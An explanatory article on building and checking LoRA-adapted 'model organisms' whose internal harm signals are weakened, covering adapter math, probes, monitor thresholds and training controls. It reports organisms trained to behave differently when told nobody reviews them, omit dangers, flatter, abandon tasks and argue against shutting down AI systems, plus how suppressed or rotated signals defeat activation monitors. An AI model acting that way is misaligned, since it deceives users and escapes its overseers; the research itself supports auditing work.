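# LoRA Fine-Tuned Model Organisms with Weakened Harm Signals, and What They Test

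## LoRA adapters, internal harm signals and model organisms

In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, either to study the flaw or to test methods for finding it. Researchers often make one with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original language model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. In one family of model organisms, the flaw is a weakened harm signal, which means that the numbers the model computes while processing a harmful request have moved closer to those it computes for a harmless one.

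These models can be used to test tools that inspect an AI system's internals as well as its answers. To find out whether such a tool can detect a weakened internal response to harm, an auditor needs a model whose response is known to be weakened. Few researchers have published organisms trained specifically for this purpose. Much of the evidence comes from organisms with other hidden behaviours, such as backdoors or secret loyalties, and from openly released models whose safety training others have altered, with or without LoRA.

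### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying these lists by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Developers set the weights in a long first round of training. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on a chosen dataset, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

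Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed changing far fewer. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W_{\text{adapted}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ expands them to the full width of the output. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins identical to the original. They hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is simple even when the model is large, and they report that in GPT-3, where the matrices are 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two can be enough.

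An adapter of rank $r$ on one matrix has $r$ × (inputs + outputs) trainable numbers (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, its adapter holds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of that. The share of the whole model is usually smaller, because people tend to adapt only some of the matrices. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, put rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, and trained 0.39% of the total.

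Small adapters also take up little storage, which makes it practical to build organisms in large sets. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 adapters to build *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours.

Rank 1 is the simplest case and the easiest to inspect. $A$ shrinks to a single row $a$ and $B$ to a single column $b$, and for an input $x$ the adapter adds

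$$\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

to the matrix's output. The product $a \cdot x$ is one number, which measures how far the input points along $a$. So the adapter reads one direction and writes one direction, and the input controls only how much of $b$ it writes. If $a$ lines up with a trigger phrase and $b$ with some topic, the phrase will push the model towards the topic. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes organisms of this kind, in which the whole adapter is one read vector of 5,120 numbers and one write vector of 17,408. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, adapted every layer of a larger model at rank 1 and got 448 such read-outs for each token. They treated the adapter as a measuring device.

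Higher-rank adapters lack this clarity because infinitely many pairs of matrices describe the same adapter. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that for any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $BM^{-1}$ and $MA$ has the same product as $B$ and $A$. A single row of $A$ therefore has no fixed meaning. At rank 1, only the scale and sign remain free. Masiak and colleagues caution that even a unique direction may not be interpretable, since one direction that holds the whole effect of fine-tuning may well mix several meanings. A higher rank also doesn't guarantee a more varied effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that trained LoRA adapters added on different tokens and found that nearly all of them lay along a single line.

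Training doesn't change $W$, so dropping the second term of the formula recovers the reference model, which is the model before the organism's training. The match is exact if the researchers trained only the adapter. Some people merge the adapter into the weights before releasing a model, but anyone who has the adapter can subtract it, up to rounding error. Recovering the reference model requires removing every adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained one to implant the behaviour and a second to stop the model from confessing it, then added both to the weights.

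A small adapter can still change a network's activations a great deal. Prasanth K writes the difference between adapted and original activations as $BAx$, but that equation holds only for the output of a single adapted matrix. When several layers have adapters, each later layer receives altered input, which also changes the output of its frozen weights. The total difference can therefore spread over many more directions than the adapter's rank $r$.

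### From activations to a measurement

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and after each one every token has a vector of 3,584 numbers. A single number in that vector rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name, so researchers look instead for a direction, a vector in the same space along which some concept varies.

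The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, writes 16 pairs of prompts that share their wording and differ in harmfulness. One prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home, and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse at home. Messenger runs all of them through the model, records the activations at the last token of each prompt, and computes

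$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation of its class. After scaling $v$ to length one, anyone can project a new activation onto it and get a single score for how far the activation lies towards the harmful side.

Separation says how well those scores keep the two classes apart. It is the gap between the two average scores, $\mu_1$ for harmful and $\mu_0$ for harmless prompts, divided by the typical spread within a class:

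$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

The $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the scores in each class, and the denominator is the pooled standard deviation. Suppose harmful prompts average 10, harmless ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 2. The separation is then 4. If fine-tuning moves the averages to 8 and 4, the separation drops to 2. It also drops to 2 if the averages stay the same and the standard deviations double, so a fall in separation alone does not show how the model changed.

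Choosing the direction can also introduce error. With 16 pairs and thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate the two groups partly by luck, and Messenger acknowledges that the method overstates separation for this reason. Scoring prompts that were not used to find the direction guards against this.

Like a difference of averages, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of each activation's numbers, but a training procedure adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the sums predict the labels well. A probe can often be more accurate than a difference of averages because it can use any feature that correlates with the labels, including unintended ones such as prompt length.

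The standard metric for a probe or any other detector is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, three harmful prompts and two harmless ones form six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. If the detector scores the harmful prompt higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

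If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, separation fixes the AUC through the formula

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76, a separation of 2 gives 0.92, and a separation of 4 gives 0.998. Beyond that the AUC has almost nowhere to go. A harm signal can lose half its strength, from 8 to 4, while the AUC barely moves, so a near-perfect AUC is poor evidence that a signal is intact. The AUC also ignores thresholds. If fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount, the ordering survives and so does the AUC, yet an alarm set to go off at a fixed score may stay silent.

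Almost every comparison between an organism and its reference model also depends on whether the researcher reuses a direction or probe from the reference model or fits a new one to the organism. If fine-tuning has changed the signal's direction without shrinking it, the signal will look weaker when measured along the old direction but not along the new one.

### Harm, refusal and ethical signals

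The harm signal is the part of the activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The refusal signal is the part that predicts or causes a refusal. The two are hard to tell apart in a well-behaved model because it refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A direction computed from the contrast for one signal will therefore also capture the other.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary chat models without added adapters and separated their measurements of harm and refusal in two ways. They read the harm signal at the last token of the user's request and the refusal signal at the last formatting token before the reply. They also examined harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. The two signals give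 different predictions only in these cases. To test whether the signals affect the model's behavior, they added the direction for each one to the activations and observed what the model did. They conclude that the two signals are distinct.

The ethical signal distinguishes morally loaded or wrong actions from neutral or acceptable ones. The text that evokes it typically describes conduct and contains no request. A short story about a man who betrays his brother is morally loaded, but a request to proofread it is harmless. A technical question about a toxin may be harmful to answer even though it doesn't describe anyone's conduct. A model could lose either the ethical signal or the harm signal and keep the other, so researchers can't assume that a result about the ethical signal applies to the harm signal without measuring both.

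Suppression means a measured weakening of a signal relative to the reference model. Disconnection means that the signal remains but no longer controls what the model does. In either case the model may comply with a request that the reference model would have refused, so the difference shows up only in the activations. Harmful and harmless requests lie closer together there after suppression, but as far apart as before after disconnection. Messenger describes both patterns among publicly released models with altered safety training, though the people who released these models had not built them as model organisms.

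The distinction matters for monitoring a model through its activations. A monitor that reads the harm signal could still work on a disconnected model but might well fail on a suppressed one. A model can also be both disconnected and suppressed, and a model whose harm signal is weakening can still refuse if enough of the signal remains to trigger refusal.

### Model organisms and narrow fine-tuning

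Biologists use the term "model organism" for a species, such as the mouse or fruit fly, that they study to learn about other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 post from Anthropic researchers, brought the term into AI safety, where misalignment means the pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. The post called for "in vitro demonstrations" of failures that people had until then discussed mostly in theory. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares this approach to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the laboratory and then try to understand it.

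The post describes two main uses for model organisms. Researchers can vary the training to learn what causes a failure, and they can test whether a proposed safeguard catches a failure they know is there. The post also recommends organisms as a testbed for fields including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* also ranks demonstrations by realism. At the lowest level, researchers explicitly train the bad behaviour in, which shows only that a model can have it. At higher levels, the behaviour appears under special circumstances, then under normal training, and finally despite training designed to prevent it. The paper treats only the upper levels as evidence about how likely a failure is. An organism deliberately trained to have a weak harm signal belongs at the lowest level. It can still be used to test a detector, but it provides little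 evidence about how often real training produces the same fault.

The biological analogy also has a weakness. Mice are informative about people because the two share much of their biology through common ancestors. A model organism and a commercial model may share an architecture and similar training text, but a researcher put the flaw in the organism by training it on a chosen dataset for a few hours or days. Experiments would have to show whether a flaw that arose by itself over a long training run would look the same inside the model.

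Most LoRA organisms are made by narrow fine-tuning, which is training on a small dataset devoted to one behaviour or subject. Such training may leave its own mark on the activations, separate from the flaw, so many teams dilute the data. For half of their organisms, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 conversations that show the hidden behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones. Teams can also use a matched control, an adapter trained in the same way on the same prompts but with responses that lack the flaw. Comparing the organism with this control isolates the flaw better than comparing it with the reference model, which also picks up the training's other effects, including changes in tone and format.

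### Tools for reading a model

Besides probes, auditors have several tools for examining activations. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People then label each direction by reading the texts that activate it. For Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, Prasanth K used dictionaries of 16,384 directions each.

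The Jacobian lens estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to output. It is named after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from the model under study into the oracle's prompt and ask ordinary questions about them, such as whether the original text was positive in tone. The answers need careful interpretation because an oracle can do well by reconstructing the original text from the activation and answering from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

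Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to learn what changed. LoRA makes this convenient because a researcher can run the same prompt with the adapter on and off, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Any of the other tools can then be used to analyze the difference. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, feed such differences to their oracle.

### Three disputed questions

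Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning weakens the harm signal. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, but this could happen either because the signal is weaker or because it no longer affects the model's replies. A measured drop may also reflect a change in the signal's direction or a wider spread of scores. Whether the signal weakens may depend on whether the adapter was trained to erase it or only to change the replies.

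A tool that distinguishes the model organism from its reference model may be detecting the weakened harm signal, the subject matter of the training data, a shift in style, or fine-tuning of any kind. Researchers can tell these apart if they have trained matched controls.

The last dispute is over whether the results carry over to models trained in other ways. A LoRA organism acquires its flaw from a short, targeted run that can change each matrix in only a few directions. Companies train their models for far longer, on far more varied data, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of supplying example answers. If such training weakened a harm signal, it might leave a fainter or different trace than an adapter does.

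## How an organism with a weakened harm signal is built and checked

To build an organism with a weakened harm signal, researchers have to choose what the training should change, what text to train on, how large an adapter to use and where to put it, and how to avoid changing the rest of the model. They then need a control and some evidence that the harm signal is weaker. Few researchers have tried to produce this flaw directly, so most of the practical knowledge comes from organisms with related flaws, such as dangerous medical advice, missing safety warnings or a tolerance for harm in moral dilemmas.

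### Behaviour or internal reading

Most builders train a behaviour by fine-tuning on examples of what the flawed model should write, without specifying which internal change should produce that text. The resulting change may not be the one they intended. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three code-writing models on harmful data until they complied with roughly 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a test set. They then fitted new probes to each model, using 300 harmful and 300 benign requests, and the AUC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means the harmful and benign averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The harm signal may have been much stronger before fine-tuning, but it was clearly still there. Someone who judged these models by their answers alone might have wrongly concluded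 that they had no harm signal.

The same uncertainty applies to a suite of organisms that comes close to having a weakened ethical signal. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven commercial and open models on personality questionnaires for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which psychologists group as the Dark Triad. Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with the answer that would score highest for the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. The researchers made eight versions of each base model, 56 in all, and gave them moral dilemmas that they had also given to human volunteers.

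In dilemmas where a harmful act brings about a greater good, models trained on all three questionnaires endorsed the act 71.9% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the unaltered models. In dilemmas where the act is wrong by both rules and consequences, endorsement rose from 22.3% to 44.3%. The Machiavellian versions reached 54.0%.

Lulla and colleagues describe the models as black boxes and did not measure activations, so the training might have suppressed the ethical signal in their organisms or merely disconnected it. It is also unclear whether all 56 were LoRA organisms. The published settings list a LoRA rank of 8 for one base model, apparently Llama 3.3 70B, and an "adapter size" for what seem to be the two Gemini models. They list neither figure for the four OpenAI models.

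Some builders target moral judgement more directly. *Spillover model organism*, posted by cds-jb on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-14B that teaches the model to take harmful shortcuts for a good cause. Another adapter with the same rank and base model, *spillover coffee unethical*, is trained on 48 synthetic documents, after which the model is meant to answer that drinking coffee is unethical. Both flaws are still behaviours in narrow domains, and the builder wants to know how far they spread to nearby topics. The changed verdict on coffee could come from a changed ethical signal or from a learned fact about coffee.

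The alternative is to train directly on the internal reading by making a probe's output part of the training objective. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) do this to try to make models safer. An organism made this way would score low on that probe almost by construction, so its builder would have to fit new probes, not used in training, to show that the signal itself had weakened.

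### Demonstrations, documents and preference pairs

The simplest training material is a set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses the organism should give. Training makes each response more likely, including features unrelated to the flaw. For example, if all the demonstrated responses are short, the model also learns to give short responses.

*Pando* (2026) is a suite of 720 organisms. Its builders trained rank-8 adapters on Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car, and kept a model only if it got more than 95% of its validation cases right. In one set-up, every demonstration ended in a bare yes or no. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 organisms from that set-up on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The organisms' score was 85.7% of the reference model's. In one example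 from the paper, an organism asked to explain its decision gives no reason. An auditor who questioned it would learn less than from an undamaged model with the same hidden rule. Lulla and colleagues report a similar fault in the Dark Triad organisms, which follow instructions poorly after training on such short answers.

Preference pairs give the training two responses to the same prompt, one to favour and one to avoid. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

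$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)}-\log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the favoured response and $y_-$ is the other one. The organism assigns a response probability $p$, and the reference model assigns it probability $p_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so if they have the same length and tone but only one mentions a danger, training mostly affects whether the organism mentions the danger.

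Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 car-buying organisms with DPO, using the same reference model and hidden rules. General knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of the written reasoning all recovered significantly, so they recommend DPO over demonstrations. Their evidence comes from small models with harmless rules and a set of medical organisms with demographic biases, all LoRA adapters. It is not yet known whether DPO preserves a model's other abilities as well when the flaw concerns harm.

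With synthetic documents, the builder writes articles, reports or forum posts that take some claim for granted, and the model learns the claim from them without seeing any examples of the behaviour. This seems a natural way to install a belief such as "this kind of act is harmless", but it can leave traces of the training in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 organisms from the Model Organism Lottery, a released suite of organisms with harmless quirks, built on a one-billion-parameter model. They compared each organism's activations on ordinary web text with those of its reference model to see whether the difference revealed the subject of the training. On a scale where 100% means that it revealed nothing, the document-trained organisms with a cake-baking quirk scored 75% to 78%.

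Another language model now writes most of the training text, whatever its format. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three handwritten examples of each flaw and had it produce thousands of prompts, each with a good answer and a flawed one. The good answers can later be used to train a control on the same prompts.

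### Rank and layers

Much of the evidence on rank comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code, but many of the open models they trained gave muddled answers, which made them hard to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead, and raised the share of coherent responses from 67% to 99%. They also made a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned with a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind, on one matrix.

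It is less clear whether a builder should use so low a rank, because the studies that vary rank disagree. For the FAR.AI post *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained adapters of 18 different ranks from 2 to 512 on insecure code, three times each, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell. Cundy had predicted such a peak. In his account, a very small adapter can't learn much, and a very large one can learn the coding task as a separate skill, but a medium-sized one can produce insecure code more easily by strengthening a malicious character the model can already play.

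The data support this weakly. The misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the test questions. Cundy also had to store the models at lower numerical precision for ranks above 192, so the middle and upper end of the range differ in precision as well as rank.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code and found that misalignment fell as rank rose, from 10.4% of responses at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, and 1.3% at rank 64. On the 7-billion and 14-billion versions, the rate stayed below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion instruct model produced a misalignment rate of 0.3% with insecure code and about 22% with bad medical advice. Rank, model size and training data evidently interact,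 so a rank that works for one organism may fail for another.

Drake and Eberstadt found that the fine-tuning method also affects the activations. They computed a misalignment direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses, then measured how closely the overall shift in activations aligned with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The value was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. All three are small, but the value for full fine-tuning stayed negative when they repeated it with other random seeds. On this model and this data, LoRA and full fine-tuning shift the activations in opposite ways along the direction an auditor would most want to read.

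Subliminal learning shows the same rise and fall more clearly. A "teacher" model told to love some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes comes to love the animal too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the student's adapter on Qwen2.5-7B. For wolves, the student named the animal in 1% of its responses at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% without any adapter. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the effect vanished under full fine-tuning. Although these experiments did not involve harm, an organism trained at one rank might likewise have little of the intended trait just because that rank was a poor choice, so it is worth training organisms at several ranks.

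Comparing ranks fairly is hard because the size of the adapter's contribution also depends on the scale $\alpha$. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a follow-up study of emergent misalignment, uses a rank-1 adapter at $\alpha = 256$ and a rank-32 adapter at $\alpha = 64$. In the standard formula, the factor $\alpha/r$ is 256 for the first and 2 for the second. The rank-32 version also adapts every eligible matrix, while the rank-1 version adapts only one. A difference between the two could therefore come from the rank, the scale or the number of matrices.

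If researchers read the harm signal at layer 20, they have to adapt something at or before that layer to weaken the reading, because an adapter can't affect anything computed before it. If they adapt only layers 25 and above, the reading for any given text will be exactly the same as in the reference model, however much the answers change, and the result will be a disconnected organism.

With a rank-1 adapter that writes straight into the layer's activations, the immediate effect on the reading has a simple form. If $v$ is the harm direction, scaled to length one, the reading changes by

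$$\alpha\,(a\cdot x)(b\cdot v)$$

The factor $b \cdot v$ measures how far the adapter's output lies along the harm direction. If it is zero, the adapter does not change the harm reading in that layer, though it may still change the reading in later layers indirectly. Anyone inspecting such an organism can compute $b \cdot v$ from the weights without running any prompts. With higher ranks or several adapted layers, the only practical check is to run prompts and measure the harm reading.

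### Keeping the change narrow

An organism is most useful if it has one flaw. Training data on one subject doesn't guarantee this, as emergent misalignment itself shows, so builders add something to hold the rest of the model in place. One option is to penalize drift. On Hugging Face, cds-jb, in *em-bad_medical-narrow*, describes one half of a pair of rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-14B. Both learned from the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice with the same settings. The narrow version had one extra term in its training objective:

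$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on bad advice} + \lambda \times \text{drift from the reference model}$$

The drift term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on a separate set of well-behaved answers to general questions. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more. Computing it for a LoRA organism takes little extra memory, because switching the adapter off gives the reference model's predictions.

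cds-jb tested both versions on eight general questions and eight reworded to be about medicine, collecting 50 answers to each. On the general questions, the broad version gave misaligned answers 23.8% of the time, the narrow version 3.8%, and the reference model never. On the medical questions, the narrow version gave misaligned answers 32.2% of the time, against 2.2% for the reference model. The penalty therefore kept most of the misalignment from spreading beyond medicine, while leaving the narrow version clearly misaligned within it. But the penalty acts only on the model's predictions, and these figures measure only its answers, so the narrow version's activations on general questions could still differ from the reference model's in ways that barely affect the next token.

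A trigger can also confine a flaw. The five organisms that Kane and colleagues built on Qwen3-8B misbehave only if the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, says that nobody reviews the responses. One of them shows what they call risk omission. In an example from its training data, a user who hasn't exercised for twelve years is running a marathon next month and asks whether to book a hotel near the start line. The organism should open with the danger to the user's health if responses are reviewed, but otherwise recommend the hotel and leave the danger out. The other four flatter bad reasoning, stop partway through long tasks, argue against shutting down AI systems and recommend tempting short-term choices. The team also trained all five to behave well with no system prompt or a generic one, which roughly doubled the number of good examples.

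Builders can also dilute the training data with ordinary conversations, or weaken the adapter after training. Wang and colleagues recommend the weakening. They average the organism's weights with those of the reference model, which for a LoRA adapter amounts to scaling it down:

$$W + q\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

At $q = 1$ the model is the organism as trained, and at $q = 0$ it is the reference model. The builder looks for a value of $q$ at which the flaw still appears reliably and the model's general abilities are close to normal. For a harm-signal organism, varying $q$ could also produce a series of models with flaws from faint to severe, which could be used to test how sensitive a detector is. The builder would have to measure the signal at each value of $q$, because it may not weaken in proportion to $q$.

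### The control

Kane and colleagues trained a control for each of their five organisms. Each control has the same rank (32), adapted matrices and prompts as its organism, including the prompts that announce no review, but all its training answers are good. For risk omission, the control learned to warn the user every time.

The first check was whether questioning could distinguish organisms from controls. It used ten attacks, such as starting the model's answer with a phrase that presupposes a confession, and collected 100 completions per attack from each model. A judge model found evidence of the hidden behaviour equally often in organisms and controls. Other behavioural tests could still work, since these attacks asked the models to explain or describe themselves. An auditor who happened to say in the system prompt that nobody reviews the responses might have seen the flaw at once.

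A short burst of further training did separate the pairs. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 blatant examples of a behaviour, updating only a small random part of its parameters, and watched how quickly it took the behaviour up. When they updated 5% of the parameters, all five organisms adopted the behaviour more strongly than their controls. If they updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and if they updated too many, both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

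The risk-omission organism trained on 7,188 examples and its control on 3,594, with the same batch size and number of passes, so the organism went through twice as many training steps. It might have learned faster just because of this longer training, but a second experiment makes that unlikely. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five organisms on examples of all five behaviours. Although the organisms had already had almost equal amounts of training, four of the five readily learned their own behaviour and not the others. The exception, the organism that leaves tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour.

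A drawback of this audit method is that the auditor must already have examples of the suspected behaviour, and Kane and colleagues don't give rates of false alarms or misses. They identified the organisms from the text the organisms generated. Whether the risk-omission organism has a weaker internal response to danger than its control is still an open question. These matched pairs would be well suited to testing this, but a harm direction fitted to requests for dangerous help might not be the right tool, since the marathon runner asks for nothing harmful.

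Comparing a model organism only with its reference model can mislead badly, as a result from Drake and Eberstadt shows. They trained models on insecure code and controls on secure code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Whenever they started from the chat model, the activations moved a long way back towards those of the raw model that preceded chat training. On a scale where −1 would mean straight back, the values lay between −0.75 and −0.80 for both secure and insecure code. Without the secure-code controls, a reader could easily have blamed the insecure code for this shift. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code also moved towards the misalignment direction.

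The drift-penalized medical adapter can serve as another kind of control. It was trained on the same bad advice as the broad version, so comparing the two isolates the spread of the flaw from the flaw itself. A matched control for a weakened harm signal would also need the same number of training steps as the organism, and responses of similar length and tone that show normal recognition of harm.

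### Checking behaviour and general ability

An organism may not show its labelled behaviour when other researchers test it. Before using the *AuditBench* models of Sheshadri and colleagues, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of them against standards fixed in advance. The hidden behaviour had to appear more than half the time on prompts that should bring it out. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the reference model also had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the six that failed included organisms labelled with flattery, self-promotion and a secret loyalty. A tool may find nothing in such a model because the model has little of the behaviour, rather than because the tool is faulty.

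An organism that shows the intended behavior at a high rate on the right prompts may show it on all prompts, so Wang and colleagues measure the rate both with and without the trigger. For their medical organisms, they used pairs of exam questions that differed only in the feature that should trigger the bias, such as the patient's sex, age or race. A good organism gives the biased answer when the feature is present and rarely gives it otherwise. The equivalent test for an organism whose harm signal should weaken only on a trigger is to measure the signal with and without the trigger, and check that the signal is normal when the trigger is absent.

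The remaining checks test whether the training damaged the model. Wang and colleagues measure general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and chat quality with MT-Bench. They also ask a judge model to distinguish the organism's written solutions to school mathematics problems from the reference model's. If the judge does no better than chance, the training has not obviously changed how the model reasons. Wang and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier organism papers. All reported how often the target behaviour occurred, four reported general knowledge in full, and none gave more than a partial measure of chat quality.

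This kind of damage can distort the results of testing a tool on an organism. Wang and colleagues compared the general-knowledge scores of the 19 organisms from the Model Organism Lottery with the success of the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations directly into words. The correlation was 0.76, and the lens did best on the organisms that had stayed closest to their reference model. The figure is rough because there were only 19 small models, and their training recipes differed in other ways too. But it suggests that a tool can fail on an organism because training damaged the model, and researchers could easily mistake this for a weakness of the tool.

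### Measuring the signal

The builder also has to measure the harm signal in the organism and the reference model, on the same prompts, because none of these checks would show whether it is weaker. Suppose harmless prompts average 2 along a harm direction in the reference model and harmful ones average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation is (6 − 2)/1 = 4 standard deviations. A monitor flags any prompt that scores above 4. Harmful prompts average two standard deviations above that threshold, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the monitor catches 98% of them and also flags 2% of harmless prompts.

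After training, the average score for harmful prompts is only 3.5 and nothing else has changed, so the separation has dropped to 1.5. The threshold is now half a standard deviation above the harmful average, and the monitor catches 31% of harmful prompts. A probe that reads the same direction still has an AUC of $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.86, which many people would call good. The table compares these figures with those for a different change that halves every score.

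| | Reference model | Harmful average falls | Every score halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless average | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful average | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap between averages | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Separation | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Harmful prompts caught at threshold 4 | 98% | 31% | 2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged at threshold 4 | 2% | 2% | 0% |

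Halving every score halves both the gap between the averages and the spread, so separation and AUC don't change. The fixed monitor, however, catches only 2% of harmful prompts, even fewer than in the other case. The signal is therefore suppressed as measured by the raw gap but not by separation or AUC, so a builder who calls an organism "suppressed" should also report the averages and standard deviations.

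The two kinds of damage also differ in how easily an operator could repair the monitor. If every score has halved, lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 restores the original performance exactly. No threshold does this if only the average score on harmful prompts has fallen. Lowering the threshold to 2.75, midway between the harmful and harmless averages, raises the share of harmful prompts caught from 31% to 77%, but the monitor then flags 23% of harmless prompts.

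The separation could also fall to 1.5 if the signal rotated without shrinking. Suppose the two class averages are as far apart as before, but the line between them now points 68 degrees away from the old direction. If the scores vary equally in all directions, the separation along the old direction is 4 × cos 68°, or about 1.5. A new direction fitted to the organism would still give a separation near 4 on fresh prompts.

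The number of prompts limits how small a change anyone can detect. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, a measured separation of 4 has a standard error of about 0.6. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 1.5 but not to 3.5. With 300 of each, the standard error is about 0.14.

The matched control needs the same measurement. If harmful prompts average 3.5 in the organism and 4.5 in the control, with everything else equal, then fine-tuning of any kind on those prompts accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost, and the flaw accounts for only the remaining 1 point.

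## The case for these organisms as tests of auditing methods

An auditor of an ordinary language model usually can't check the result. If a tool suggests that the model has a hidden preference, there may be no other way to confirm it. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed a flaw. The builder of a model organism knows what its flaw is and can therefore tell whether the auditor's answer is right.

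### The argument from a known answer

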